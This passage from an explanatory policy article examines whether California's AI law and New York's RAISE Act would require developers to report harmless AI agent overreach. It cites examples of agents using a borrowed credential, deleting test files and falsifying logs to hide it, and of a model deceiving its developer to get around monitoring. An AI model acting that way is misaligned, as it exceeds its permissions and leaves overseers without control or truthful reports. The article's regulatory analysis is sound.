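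A harmless overreach would almost never qualify in California, because most of the law's definition requires actual harm. That part covers loss of control over a model, or tampering with or theft of its weights, that causes death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The agent that borrowed a credential to launch a website caused none of these harms.

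Under one part of the definition, which does not depend on harm, a developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. An agent that falsified its logs to hide the borrowed credential would come closer to meeting this requirement, but doing so for a website launch would hardly suggest a catastrophic risk. Even the attack on Hugging Face is a doubtful case, since nobody was hurt and the agents were taking part in a security test.

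New York's legislators amended the RAISE Act to bring it close to California's law, so the answer there is probably the same. The Act's shorter deadline for reporting serious incidents doesn't affect whether a developer must report a harmless one.

A high threshold is reasonable because a state office that received 1,000 reports a day of borrowed credentials and deleted test files would soon be in the same position as UBS's operations staff. But a state could ask for quarterly totals, graded by the damage each act might have done. Regulators could then see whether serious overreach was becoming more common before it hurt anyone.
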